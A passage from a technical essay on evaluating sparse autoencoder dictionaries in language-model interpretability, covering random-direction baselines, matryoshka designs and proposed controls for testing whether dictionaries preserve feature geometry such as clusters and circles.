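The editing test changes one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that others, such as the language its people speak, stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each entry and then predict from the description when the entry would be active. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained dictionary and 88% for the one kept near its random starting values.

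The restricted dictionaries perform nearly as well as the fully trained ones. Across two models and several designs, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better concept detection in 21 and better editing in 20. The researchers present the results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

They did not look for clusters or circles, so their results do not show that these shapes are artefacts. A dictionary entry that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction can still have a component of length 0.6 in some learned direction. If many entries shared this component, any two of them would have a cosine of about 0.36, which is enough to form a clear cluster. But the results do undermine the argument that the shapes can be trusted because a dictionary with high scores must have found the model's own directions.

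The restricted dictionaries would also be good controls for claims about geometry. Repeating Li and colleagues' analysis on a dictionary whose directions are fixed at random would be a stricter test than their shuffled labels. In such a dictionary, entries with slightly similar directions might still respond to similar text, but any link between cosine and co-occurrence could not come from learned directions.

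Another control could help interpret the uneven cloud of directions that Li and colleagues found. Korznikov and colleagues drew some of their random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. These directions should be spread unevenly without representing any learned features. If their spread resembled that of a trained dictionary, we could learn little about features from the uneven cloud.

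### Better dictionaries and better tests

Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so one remedy is to combine several widths. A matryoshka dictionary does this with nested parts, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself. This pushes general concepts into the smallest part and reduces absorption, but it increases hedging in the small parts because they are narrow dictionaries.

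Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two problems by giving the smaller parts less weight in the loss. In a toy example with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner part made the two errors nearly cancel. On Gemma-2-2b, they gave each part about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting dictionary did better than both an ordinary dictionary and a standard matryoshka one on several benchmarks. One of those benchmarks was detecting concepts from a few entries, but random directions also do fairly well on it. Chanin and colleagues do not expect a single setting to suit every feature.

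All these designs still learn single directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that future dictionaries should treat whole shapes as their basic units. Grouping existing entries by when they are active can already recover some circles and curves that individual entries hide. There is less reason to think that any of the remedies recovers clusters more accurately, because the tests were not designed to measure that. Chanin and colleagues used perpendicular known directions in their toy experiments, Korznikov and colleagues used random ones, and Bhalla and colleagues placed their known shapes at random relative to each other. Features therefore never overlapped because they were correlated.

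Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with more structured correlations. The average cosine similarity between a true feature and the most similar dictionary entry was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other three designs. This measures whether a dictionary finds each direction, but studying geometry also requires checking whether it preserves the angles between them.

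The BOWS word autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues would suit such a test because it combines correlations from real text with word directions that can be read from the weights. Researchers could train a dictionary on the autoencoder's activations, match its entries to words, and compare the cosines between entries with those between the words' directions in the weights. The samples would have to be shorter than in the original experiments, perhaps single records, so that fewer words are active at once.

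Researchers could also repeat the test on the same text with wider autoencoders, in which the months' directions become nearly perpendicular. A dictionary that recovers the geometry should show this change. If the months form the same overlapping circle in the dictionary at every width, the overlap comes from how the dictionary responds to correlated words, and a similar circle in a language model's dictionary would be weak evidence about the model.
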